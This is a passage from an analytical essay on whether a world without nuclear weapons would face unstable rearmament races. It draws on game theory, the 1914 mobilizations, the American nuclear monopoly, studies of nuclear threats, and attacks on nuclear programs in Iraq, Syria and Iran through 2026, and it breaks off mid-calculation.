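Kahn and Schelling both drew on the outbreak of the First World War. In 1914 the continental powers had large reserve armies, which railroads could carry to the border in a few days. In passages from *Arms and Influence* collected in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), Schelling argues that a country prepared for war by the same steps it would take to start one, so a precaution looked like an attack. Stopping was also dangerous, because any pause would disrupt the timetables. Russia could have mobilized against Austria-Hungary alone, but it could not have switched to full mobilization if Germany then attacked.

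Germany had the strongest reason to hurry. Under its Schlieffen Plan, it had to win major victories before Russia's slower army was ready. As Ford explains, deciding to mobilize therefore meant, in effect, deciding to go to war. Kahn saw a race to rebuild nuclear weapons as a "mobilization war" of the same kind, in which the side that mobilized best over a short period could dominate the other.

Historians, including those in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), dispute how much the timetables mattered. Marc Trachtenberg emphasizes that Russia decided on secret preparations on July 24 and 25, and that German generals pressed for action mainly because they found out. On July 28 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, warned that the military situation was getting worse by the day. Trachtenberg largely agrees that Russia's general mobilization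 on July 30 cut short negotiations that might have succeeded. But he says only the danger of war had made governments interested in negotiating. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, pressed Austria to accept a settlement only after he learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilization.

The political scientist Dale Copeland replies that Germany wanted a continental war before Russia grew too strong, so the order in which countries mobilized hardly matters. The historian Stephen Schuker largely agrees. The National Interest's *The Great War* also calls the timetable account mistaken, though not worthless, and reports that historians now give more weight to German responsibility.

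Governments also gave up some of the benefits of speed for political reasons. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, the French president kept his troops ten kilometers behind the border so that an accidental clash would not make France look like the aggressor. The advantage of attacking was also partly an illusion. Van Evera (1984) points out that machine guns, barbed wire and railroads had helped defenders, yet Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would win short, decisive wars.

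The events of 1914 therefore support a weaker claim than Schelling's. They suggest that a race to mobilize can leave governments too little time to reach a settlement, and that a mistaken belief that moving first brings an advantage can be as dangerous as a correct one. They are poor evidence that a race can cause a war when no government is already willing to fight.

Rearmament would also be easier to halt than the mobilizations of 1914. Schelling worried most about preparations that cannot be sustained. Bombers that take off on a warning, for example, must eventually return short of fuel and less ready than before, so a government's leaders feel pressure to use them while they can. A half-built nuclear weapon does not become less ready in this way, so a government that stopped work would lose only time, although it would need to know that its rival had stopped too.

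### A game between two disarmed states

Suppose two disarmed states, A and B, must each decide whether to rearm, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented payoffs for A, and B's are the mirror image.

| | B refrains | B rearms |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 4 | 0 |
| A rearms | 3 or 5 | 2 |

If rearming alone pays 3, this is a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Each state does best if both refrain, but will refrain only if it trusts the other enough to do the same. If A thinks B will refrain with probability p, A can expect 4p from refraining and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from rearming, so refraining is better only if p is greater than two-thirds.

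If rearming alone pays 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A can now expect 2 + 3p from rearming, which is more than the 4p it can expect from refraining, however much it trusts B. Even if A were certain that B would refrain, it would rearm and take 5 instead of 4. B reasons the same way, so each ends up with 2 when both could have had 4.

A state rearms only out of fear in the stag hunt, but also for gain in the prisoner's dilemma. Which model fits therefore depends on whether a government would value a brief nuclear monopoly more than lasting mutual disarmament. The best evidence comes from the few nuclear monopolies that states have had.

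The two-thirds figure is for trust in one other country, but a former nuclear power would have eight to worry about. If rearmament by any one of them would be as bad as rearmament by B, the country needs a two-thirds chance that all eight will refrain. If the eight decide independently, each must be about 95 percent likely to refrain. That figure is an upper limit, because in practice some countries would be less of a worry than others. Britain, for example, would worry much less about France than about Russia.

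The political scientist Robert Jervis used both games to study the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) argues that the strongest force behind the dilemma is the fear of being exploited, the outcome with a payoff of 0 here. If a state that refrained alone would get 1 instead, the trust it needs to refrain in the stag hunt falls from two-thirds to one-half. A state that can survive being cheated can also wait to see what its rival does before choosing. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash program thought the United States was safe enough to let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

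Raising the 0 to 1 does not solve the prisoner's dilemma, because rearming alone still has a higher payoff (5) than mutual restraint (4). But a rival that is hard to destroy is also hard to coerce, so the measures that protect it would probably make a monopoly less valuable too.

Military planners may also overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on building railroads near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would.

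### How war would change the payoffs

For a state that is losing a conventional war, mutual restraint means defeat. Suppose it values mutual restraint at 1 instead of 4. Its expected value is then p if it refrains and 2 + p if it rearms, even in the version where rearming alone is worth only 3, so it will rearm whatever it thinks its enemy will do. The winning side might still prefer that neither rearm, but it can see that its enemy will, so it rearms too. Ford makes the related point that the ability of other states to rebuild would do little to deter a country that wanted nuclear weapons to counter a neighbor's stronger conventional forces.

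Schelling's claim that war would make rebuilding urgent therefore holds if even one side is losing, as long as that side has enough time and working factories. The claim is strongest for a long war between large countries, like the one he remembered from the 1940s. It is weak for a war that ends in six weeks, or one in which the winner controls the skies over the loser's factories.

Harald Müller (2017), a German political scientist, objects in *Icon off the mark* that governments expecting such a war would never have disarmed completely. They would have stopped at perhaps 50, 100 or several hundred weapons. He criticizes Schelling for removing nuclear weapons from today's world and leaving everything else unchanged. Müller argues that to reach zero, the major powers would have to work through their disputes and disarm in small steps, and each success could build trust for the next. Bollfrass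 (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, similarly argues that the powers would disarm only after concluding that no one could rule the world with a handful of nuclear weapons.

Müller had already made a broader case in *Icons Off the Mark* (*The Nonproliferation Review*, 2013), which criticized both Schelling and Waltz. Waltz had defended nuclear deterrence against efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and Schelling had defended it against disarmament. Müller argues that both assume past experience will apply easily to the future and describe the historical record in a way that favors deterrence. He also thinks their reliance on strategic rationality leads them into contradictions when they compare the risks of different nuclear worlds. In his view, these flaws make a disarmed world look less desirable and less feasible than it might be.

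The charge of contradiction is only partly fair. A rational leader could be patient in an armed world, where submarines guarantee retaliation, but hasty in a disarmed one, where a rival's head start might leave the country defenseless. Still, Schelling relies on decades of good judgment in the armed world while examining the disarmed one mainly at its worst moment.

Müller's 2017 argument is harder to answer, at least for states that have just disarmed. But Jervis observes that leaders cannot bind their successors, and that a state content with the present order may later become dissatisfied. A race therefore seems least likely in the first years after disarmament, when former nuclear powers could rebuild fastest. It would become more likely if relations worsened decades later, when states that had let their weapons complexes decay would need much longer to rebuild.

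### How long a monopoly would last

The monopoly window is the detection delay plus the rival's rebuilding time, minus the leader's rebuilding time. If A and B each need 60 days to rebuild, and B discovers A's program after 20 days and immediately starts its own, the window is 20 days.

If both sides could rebuild faster, the window would stay the same, but they would have less time to negotiate. The last column of the table shows this time as the number of days between B's discovery and A's first weapon.

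| Days each side needs | A armed | B armed | Monopoly window | Time to negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | Day 360 | Day 380 | 20 days | 340 days |
| 60 | Day 60 | Day 80 | 20 days | 40 days |
| 30 | Day 30 | Day 50 | 20 days | 10 days |
| 15 | Day 15 | Day 35 | 20 days | None |

If two states both kept their factories ready to rearm, neither would gain an advantage over the other, and they could destroy the chance of a settlement. The period when one state has rearmed and the other has not would change only if one became faster at rearming than its rival.

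Slow rebuilding also has a drawback, because small percentage differences in speed matter more. If B needed 10 percent longer than expected, the window would grow by 3 days in a 30-day race but by 36 days in a 360-day race. But a year-long program also gives inspectors more to find. On balance, slow rebuilding looks safer, since A would have to keep its lead for 340 days while other governments knew what it was doing.

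The detection delay also includes the time B's government takes to accept the evidence and act on it, so an inspector might detect a program on day 5 and B might not respond until day 50. Ford cites weapons inspector David Kay's warning that governments tend to overlook violations when admitting them would force hard decisions. Kay's example was the Allied inspectors who ignored evidence that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars. Ford also quotes an analyst who doubted that an American president would restart weapons production for anything but the gravest threat if this would prompt countries around the world to do the same.

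### When a strike would pay

A state with a nuclear monopoly is tempted to strike only if its attack can destroy its rival's ability to rebuild before the rival has a weapon. Otherwise, it would start a nuclear war and face a nuclear-armed enemy a few weeks later.

If A built another weapon every five days after its first, it would have four by day 75, just before B finished its own. That might be more than enough to destroy a single known plant, but if B could rebuild at any of 12 well-separated workshops, four bombs would leave at least eight of them intact.

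The attack could also lengthen the window. If each bomb set B back ten days and A could build another in five, B would fall further behind with every attack for as long as A could find targets. A vulnerable rival could lose its whole program this way, even if the original window was short. But if B had 12 separate workshops, bombing one might hardly delay its first weapon.

In general, states fight pre-emptive wars when the advantage of striking first outweighs the losses from war, according to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*. For example, two states might be disputing something worth 100, and whichever strikes first has a 70 percent chance of winning all of it. If war would inflict losses of 10 on each state, each can expect 60 from striking first, and no division of 100 can give both of them 60. If the losses would be 25 each, each can expect only 45, so a peaceful deal is possible.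 Game Theory 101 says the advantage of striking first rarely exceeds the losses in practice, though even a small advantage leaves less room for a deal.

In a race to rearm, the harm an attacker would suffer would depend mainly on whether its rival could still retaliate. Schelling's belief that governments would keep secret stocks of fissile material therefore partly weakens his conclusion. If B had such a stock, it could finish its first weapon much sooner than A expected, and A could not be sure of destroying material it had not found. A leader who expected hidden stocks would have reason to doubt that A's monopoly was real.

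The state that is behind might be more tempted to attack. In the 60-day example, B knows for 40 days that A is ahead and that neither has a nuclear weapon yet. B could attack A's plants with conventionally armed aircraft and missiles without risking an immediate nuclear reply. The two states could use those 40 days to negotiate, but B could also use them to attack, and it would have less time left to do so every day.

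### What would make the race stable

Schelling wanted states to spread out their standby plants for this reason. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz, whom Ford cites, think modern tunneling would let states bury and disperse the necessary facilities well enough to make a successful first strike much less likely. Ford replies that a state would have to protect the whole system, including its stores, assembly plants, delivery vehicles and communications, because an attacker could stop rearmament by destroying any essential part. Building 12 plutonium workshops would achieve little if they all relied on one factory for explosives. A state would need several sets of facilities, each able to produce a weapon without the others.

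Inspection makes this harder. Schelling pointed out in 2009 that if inspectors had access to stored warheads, the warheads' locations could not be kept secret from an attacker. The same would be true of declared standby plants. States could still protect the plants with depth, distance and numbers, but this would be expensive and would give inspectors more sites to watch.

Early detection is the most efficient way to shorten the monopoly. If inspectors detect the breakout a day earlier, the monopoly is a day shorter and there is one more day for negotiation, whereas a faster factory in B only shortens the monopoly. Müller adds that a state which wanted to rebuild quickly would have to keep experts in practice, and that their exercises would leave traces for inspectors to find.

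However, a state that relies entirely on warning has to act on ambiguous evidence. Schelling described the same problem with missiles that had to be launched within minutes of a warning. Their owner could respond at once and risk starting a war over a false alarm, or wait and risk losing the missiles. He preferred forces that could survive a surprise attack, partly because an enemy who knew those forces were safe could be calmer too. In a world without nuclear weapons, a state whose plants would survive an attack could spend two weeks checking a suspicious report, but a state with one exposed plant might feel it had to start rearming immediately.

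Missile defenses could weaken a violator's advantage or prolong it. Ford reports the argument that they would make the violator's first few weapons less useful and so give others time to rebuild. But if the violator has the defenses, its rival's first few weapons may not get through, and the violator's monopoly would in effect last until the rival had enough weapons to overwhelm the defenses.

The most direct solution is for each state to be able to match any rearmament as soon as it begins. There would then be no window in which one state was armed alone. In the game, the payoffs of 0, 3 and 5 would disappear, leaving a choice between 4 for mutual restraint and 2 for mutual rearmament. A state would have no reason to rearm first, even if it did not trust its rival and even if the game had been a prisoner's dilemma. A state losing a war is again the exception, because it might prefer two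 nuclear arsenals to defeat.

Real states could not respond instantly or at exactly the same speed. Under the crash rearmament agreement that Schelling imagined, inspectors would therefore hold the faster side back. If state A needed 60 days to rearm and state B needed 150, A would have to wait 90 days before final assembly, and in a war B could use that time to bomb A's plants.

Matching a rival's rearmament is also simpler with two states than with many. If China rearmed, India might follow, and Pakistan would then feel threatened by a program not aimed at it. Ford reports the fear that such reactions would spread like "wildfire". But Mazarr and the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who both wrote in favor of virtual arsenals, expected a race to be less unstable than Schelling did.

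A race could therefore remain stable if rebuilding is slow compared with detection, if the rivals are about equally fast, and if each has more complete sets of plants than the other could destroy while it alone had nuclear weapons. Having plants that would survive matters most, because it removes much of the reason to strike even if inspectors detect the rebuilding late. This would be easier for Russia, the United States and China, which have the territory and money to disperse their facilities, than for Israel or North Korea. Jervis similarly observed that in conventional war large states can safely wait where small ones cannot. Schelling's "nervous world" is thus most plausible where one rival is small, or where a war is already under way and one side is losing.

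## What history shows about short monopolies and near-nuclear rivals

Schelling's fourth premise is that the first state to rebuild nuclear weapons could coerce its rivals or destroy their means of rebuilding. No state has ever rebuilt nuclear weapons in a disarmed world. But the United States once had the world's only nuclear weapons, and governments have several times bombed an enemy's nuclear plants before the enemy could finish a weapon.

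### The American monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power for about four years, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. It dropped two bombs on Japan within a month of its test, and Japan announced its surrender six days after the second. This is the best example of a few nuclear weapons forcing an enemy to give in, but historians still disagree about which pressure on Japan mattered most. Japan had already lost most of its navy and merchant fleet, American bombers had burned more than 60 of its cities, and the Soviet Union declared war on it two days after Hiroshima.

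The United States got much less from the Soviet Union. Secretary of State James Byrnes expected the bomb to strengthen his position at a conference in London in September 1945, but the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about it and conceded little. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused to accept the Baruch Plan, under which the United States would have given up its weapons only after an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Stalin blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but these could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, after an airlift had shown that the city could survive it.

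The American arsenal was also smaller than outsiders assumed. According to figures the historian David Alan Rosenberg published in 1982, the United States had 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, all of them unassembled. A team of 39 people needed two days to put one together, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Truman's government never adopted this as policy, partly because many Americans would have found a surprise attack repugnant and partly because it probably would not have worked. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic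 attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. American intelligence also knew little about where the Soviet nuclear plants were, and an attack did not seem urgent because the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953.

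The American monopoly lasted four years, far longer than a monopoly would be likely to last in a race between prepared rivals, yet it neither disarmed the Soviet Union nor made it obedient. This counts against Schelling, but a state that rearmed today might do better, because it could have accurate missiles, satellite pictures of its rival's plants and perhaps hydrogen bombs. Schelling was also thinking of governments already fighting a major war. Truman would have had to start a war to exploit his monopoly against the Soviet Union, but he was already at war with Japan and used the bombs there as soon as they were ready.

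### Studies of nuclear threats

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used a much larger sample to test how much nuclear weapons help a state coerce others. They studied more than 200 "compellent threats" from 1918 to 2001, in which a state demands that another change the status quo and threatens force if it refuses. They counted a threat as successful if the target complied without the challenger having to use force. They included nuclear states' threats even when these didn't mention nuclear weapons, because the target would have known about the weapons anyway.

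The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, reports that nuclear states succeeded only 10 times in the 210 cases. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Sechser and Fuhrmann put the success rate at 20 percent for nuclear states and more than 30 percent for other states. Ten successes at 20 percent implies only about 50 threats by nuclear states. With so few, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the gap may be due to chance and does not show that having nuclear weapons makes threats less effective. A large advantage for nuclear states would probably still have been visible.

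Their explanation is that threats work when the challenger could either seize what it wants or punish the target with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are bad at seizing territory, and a government that used them over a limited dispute would face a severe political backlash. This reasoning applies less well to a race to rearm, in which the first state to finish a weapon could enforce its demands by bombing its rival's plants. During a major war, a government might also find the backlash bearable.

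Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, in the same journal issue, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Kroenig used a standard list of international crises and found that when two nuclear-armed states confronted each other, the one with more warheads was more likely to achieve its goals. He defended the result on the blog Duck of Minerva, calling it "strong and unambiguous" and writing that it also held in a sample of all states. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal studied something closer to a monopoly in *Winning with the Bomb* (2009). In their data, nuclear states tended to prevail over opponents without nuclear weapons, and did so in shorter crises, but had no such advantage over nuclear opponents.

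Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only demands to change the status quo, but a state can also win a crisis by keeping what it already has. Nuclear weapons may be more useful for resisting demands than for making them. If so, a state that rearmed first would be safe from attack but might still have trouble making its rival stop rearming.

Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both sides have drawn the wrong lessons, because states choose which crises to enter. A government that expects to give in can do so early, so the crises that reach an ultimatum tend to be between well-matched opponents. Counting who won those crises therefore reveals little about how much nuclear weapons helped. They treat surprise threats separately because the target had no chance to avoid the crisis. An ultimatum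 after a secret breakout would be a surprise threat, so the average success rate of past threats is a poor guide to whether it would succeed.

### Bollfrass's reply to Schelling

Bollfrass doubts that a few nuclear weapons would be worth racing for. Following the writer Ward Wilson, he argues that the one thing nuclear weapons do well is destroy cities, and that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, the Confederate capital, but the fighting ended only when Union forces had surrounded the Confederate armies. A handful of nuclear weapons would be poorly suited to defeating an army. Bollfrass also cites Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former US national security adviser, whose explanation of why the Cold War superpowers never fought each other leaves out nuclear deterrence. If that explanation is right, removing nuclear weapons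 would not remove what kept the peace.

The Harmon committee's estimate supports Bollfrass where the target is a very large country with a strong army. But "never" is hard to reconcile with Japan in 1945 unless, as Wilson believes, the Soviet attack made Japan surrender. Small countries are also more vulnerable. Four or five bombs could ruin most of Israel's cities, for example. In Schelling's scenario, the first targets are nuclear plants, not cities or armies, so a state could fail to win the war with its first few bombs and still use them to stay the only nuclear power.

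### India and Pakistan before 1998

For about a decade before 1998, India and Pakistan, which had already fought three wars, were each widely thought to be able to assemble nuclear weapons quickly. Neither admitted having any. India had tested a device in 1974, and Pakistan could enrich uranium to weapons grade by the mid-1980s.

Schelling would have expected India and Pakistan to plan attacks on each other's nuclear plants, and in the early 1980s India was reportedly considering one on Kahuta, where Pakistan enriched uranium. But in December 1988 they signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of these facilities every January since 1992, even when they were close to war. Rivals with latent weapons can evidently reach an agreement that makes a first strike less likely, although each country decides which of its facilities to list.

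India and Pakistan also got through two serious crises without war, one over a huge Indian military exercise in the winter of 1986–87 and one over Kashmir in 1990. The political scientist Devin Hagerty argued in *Nuclear Deterrence in South Asia* (1995) that both were cautious in 1990 because each believed the other could use nuclear weapons. Others doubt that either government wanted a war, and American envoys were working to calm both.

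India tested nuclear weapons on May 11, 1998, and Pakistan followed 17 days later. India did not try to coerce Pakistan in the interval, presumably because it assumed that Pakistan already had usable bombs. The next year, with both countries openly armed, they fought a limited war in the Kargil district of Kashmir. Two crises and one war are too few to show that latent weapons kept the peace better than finished ones did, but the decade before 1998 was calmer than Schelling's argument suggests. Both countries probably had components ready by the early 1990s, so that decade is most relevant to the earliest stage of disarmament, when states have taken their weapons apart but kept the pieces.

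### Attacks on nuclear programs

In other regions, states have attacked nuclear programs. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Israel said Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Saddam Hussein to commit to a new secret weapons program based on enriching uranium. Inspectors learned its full extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

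In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor. Syria cleared the site and did not rebuild. It had one large plant, still unfinished, and depended on help from North Korea, while Iraq had money and thousands of its own technicians. So a strike is more likely to end a program that depends on a single plant than one with a broad mobilization base. Former nuclear powers would have the broadest bases.

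In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined when states attacked nuclear facilities, or seriously considered it, between 1941 and 2000. Attacks were more likely if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if their foreign policies differed sharply, and if the country with the program was highly autocratic. Many of the attacks took place during wars, such as the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in Norway in 1943 and Iraq's bombing of Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr in the 1980s. In peacetime, governments have more often considered attacking and then decided against it. In 1963 and 1964, American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear plants, but China tested its first bomb in October 1964 without interference.

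Most countries with latent capacity have never faced an attack of this kind. Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024) finds that latency brings some security and influence, but that it can also cause arms races and preventive attacks. An unarmed state might deter an attack by threatening to build weapons in response, by threatening to retaliate later once it has built them, or by leaving its enemy unsure whether it already has them. The outcome depends largely on whether others believe the state will remain unarmed if they leave it alone, as they generally do with Japan, Germany and Brazil. A state that seems to be moving toward a bomb gives its enemies a reason to attack before it has one.

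In a disarmed world, all the former nuclear powers would have latent capacity, and in quiet years most of them might look like Japan. A crisis could change that within weeks, even if none of them had built anything new.

### Iran

Iran is the most recent and by far the largest case of an attack on latent capacity. Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67 percent uranium-235 and kept only a small stock of enriched uranium. American officials estimated that it would then need about a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year, and in 2021 it started enriching to 60 percent.

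Uranium enriched to 60 percent is much closer to weapons grade, about 90 percent, than it sounds. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 60 percent enrichment, there are two atoms of uranium-238 for every three of uranium-235, and at 90 percent there is one for every nine. By the time Iran reached 60 percent, its centrifuges had removed more than 99 percent of the uranium-238. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran would probably need less than a week to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb. Turning that uranium into a weapon would have taken months longer, and American intelligence agencies judged that spring that Iran was not building one.

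On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and on June 22 the United States bombed three nuclear sites. The Otago Daily Times' *Is Tehran actually holding any cards?* reports that Trump declared the program "obliterated", while an American military assessment concluded that the strikes had probably set it back one or two years.

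The fate of the uranium is still unknown. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent when the attacks began. That contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between 10 and 11 significant quantities. Iran stored at least some of the enriched uranium in tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance, and asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied that the tunnels had been attacked, and did not let the inspectors in.

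Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has seen. It told the IAEA about the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. By a rough calculation, even a small plant with about 170 of Iran's better centrifuges could turn part of the missing stock into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in around a month, if the centrifuges work and Iran can get at the stock.

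Diplomacy and further attacks have both failed to settle the matter. Iran agreed to new inspection procedures in September 2025, then canceled them in November after the IAEA's board demanded a full account of its uranium. American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on February 17 and 26, 2026. Middle East Eye (2026) reports that Britain's national security adviser attended the last talks and thought they had made progress, and that Britain did not consider Iran a nuclear threat at the time. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and starting a war that was still unresolved in early December.

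A US-Iranian memorandum of June 17 was supposed to end the war, and it promised to maintain the nuclear "status quo" during negotiations. Dolzikova pointed out in *The Nuclear Question* that outsiders did not know what the status quo was. The ceasefire collapsed in July. On September 9 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any action. Iran said it would accept inspections only as part of a wider settlement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

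By November, the only site inspectors had visited in the previous quarter was the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Negotiations had stalled over the enriched uranium (Webindia123, *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict*, 2026). Iran's security chief insists that the uranium will not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

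Iran's experience supports Schelling's expectation that a state's capacity to build weapons can make it a target. Its enemies attacked because it might have nuclear weapons in a few months. They used conventional weapons, which a state without nuclear weapons would still have. The 2025 strikes are better evidence for his view than the 2026 war, because in 2026 the attackers also wanted to change Iran's government.

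But the attacks also show how hard it is to disarm a country from the air. The United States and Israel could bomb almost anywhere in Iran and had excellent intelligence about its program. Before the attacks, the IAEA had verified all but 8 of the 440.9 kilograms. The attacks wrecked the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but nearly 18 months later the inspectors cannot account for enough material to make about ten bombs. A state that bombed a rival's plants in a race to rearm might also lose track of the material it most needed to find.

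The attacks on Iran cannot show how disarmed states would treat each other. The United States has thousands of nuclear warheads and Israel is believed to have about 90, so both could attack knowing that they could still deter Iran if it built a bomb. A disarmed attacker would have no such protection if it missed part of its rival's weapons program. That might make it more cautious, but it would also have more to lose by waiting, because the rival could rearm first and leave it defenseless. The United States and Israel were also enforcing a restriction that they did not accept for themselves, rather than a treaty that applied equally to everyone, and they had treated Iran's government as an enemy for more than 40 years.

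## Virtual arsenals as a replacement for weapons

Schelling treated the capacity to rebuild nuclear weapons as the main danger of a disarmed world, but some supporters of abolition see it as the main safeguard. They argue that if every major power can rebuild, a state has little reason to break out, because its rivals would soon have weapons too.

### From international plants to national factories

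The idea goes back to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which Acheson (1946) sent to the American secretary of state, who had appointed a committee to study the control of atomic energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that a treaty backed only by inspectors would not give adequate security. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium, run every plant that could make bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations could still run safer reactors under license.

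But in 1946 the dangerous plants that mattered were all in the United States, so other countries would have had to either trust the Americans not to seize them, or build secret plants of their own. The Authority would therefore put similar plants and stockpiles in several countries, to create a "strategic balance". A government that seized those on its territory would gain little, because its rivals could seize theirs. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a seizure would also be "a clear signal of warlike intent", so nobody could use atomic weapons by surprise. The Soviet Union rejected the version of the plan that reached the United Nations, and nobody has tried it.

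Jonathan Schell, an American writer who campaigned against nuclear weapons, wanted individual states to keep the capacity to rebuild them. In *The Abolition* (1984), he looked for a way to get rid of the weapons without a world government, which hardly any state wanted. He proposed giving up the weapons but keeping deterrence, so that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". According to Ford, Schell's treaty would permit "considerable preparations" for making nuclear weapons and define how ready each state could be. Zaluar, in *A Realistic Approach to Nuclear Disarmament*, puts the rebuilding time in Schell's scheme at weeks. If the treaty failed, the world would return to something like the Cold War balance of terror, so Schell could argue that the worst result of trying was roughly what people were already living with. This argument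 ignores the interval in which only one side has weapons.

Under Mazarr's 1997 proposal, states would keep much more, storing their missiles, guidance sets and warheads instead of destroying them. A stored warhead is still a nuclear weapon, so a state that had only taken its warheads off their missiles would not have reached zero in the strict sense. Ford treats the scheme as closely related to "de-alerting", making existing weapons slower to launch.

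Nuclear powers already use a milder form of this idea. Even Kahn, who thought a disarmed world hopelessly unstable, wrote in the 1980s that a mobilization base could deter the Soviet Union from cheating on arms control. In 1994 the Clinton administration adopted a policy of leading in reductions while keeping warheads in reserve as a hedge, and in 2010 the Obama administration said that better factories would let it keep fewer warheads in reserve. Ford himself, speaking for the Bush administration, told a conference in Nagasaki in 2007 that the capacity to rebuild might have to help deter breakout at zero. But in all these policies the factories back up existing weapons, and nobody knows how well they would work alone.

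### Deliberate and incidental capacity

No realistic treaty would eliminate the incidental capacity that Ford distinguishes from deliberate capacity. Perkovich and Acton, in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, point out that even if former nuclear powers razed their weapons complexes and put all their fissile material under safeguards, their experts would still give them a head start over everyone else. They suggest that states with such "passive" postures would need at least several months to rebuild.

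They also expect strong domestic pressure to keep more than that. Opposition parties could accuse a government of leaving the country defenseless, and weapons laboratories would lobby to keep their staff. Perkovich and Acton think it was no coincidence that South Africa eliminated its arsenal in secret. Once one state insisted on deliberately keeping the capacity to rearm, the others would do the same or refuse to give up their last weapons.

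Zaluar, a Brazilian diplomat, is more relaxed about virtual arsenals. He thinks they are inevitable in any industrial society and already exist in many countries that have never had nuclear weapons. The former nuclear powers would have an advantage at first, but it would shrink as their experts died. He welcomes the shrinking gap because it would make the nuclear order fairer.

If some capacity is unavoidable, states have to decide how much to add to it and under what rules. The best argument for a deliberate program is that incidental capacity is uneven. A country with a large plutonium industry might need months to build a weapon, while its neighbor might need years. A treaty that ignored this difference would give the first country an advantage that nobody had negotiated.

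### How much a violator would gain

A treaty based on these proposals would list what each state could keep, such as trained staff, standby plants, non-nuclear parts and perhaps a guarded stock of fissile material. It would set a minimum time for turning these into a weapon. Inspectors would check that every state kept to these limits. States would protect their plants against attack, and if one state began to build weapons, those it threatened would do the same.

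The game in which two disarmed states choose whether to rearm shows why this might work. Mutual restraint was worth 4 to each state, mutual rearmament was worth 2, and in the more dangerous version rearming alone was worth 5. If these are values per month and governments look ten years ahead, mutual restraint is worth 480 to each state. A state that breaks out and has a monopoly for one month gets 5, then 2 in each of the remaining 119 months, for a total of 243. Schell's factories therefore only have to make the monopoly short, and do not have to threaten immediate punishment.

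But the violator might use its month to make the monopoly permanent, by destroying its rival's plants. If the chance of this is q, breaking out is worth

600q + 243(1 − q)

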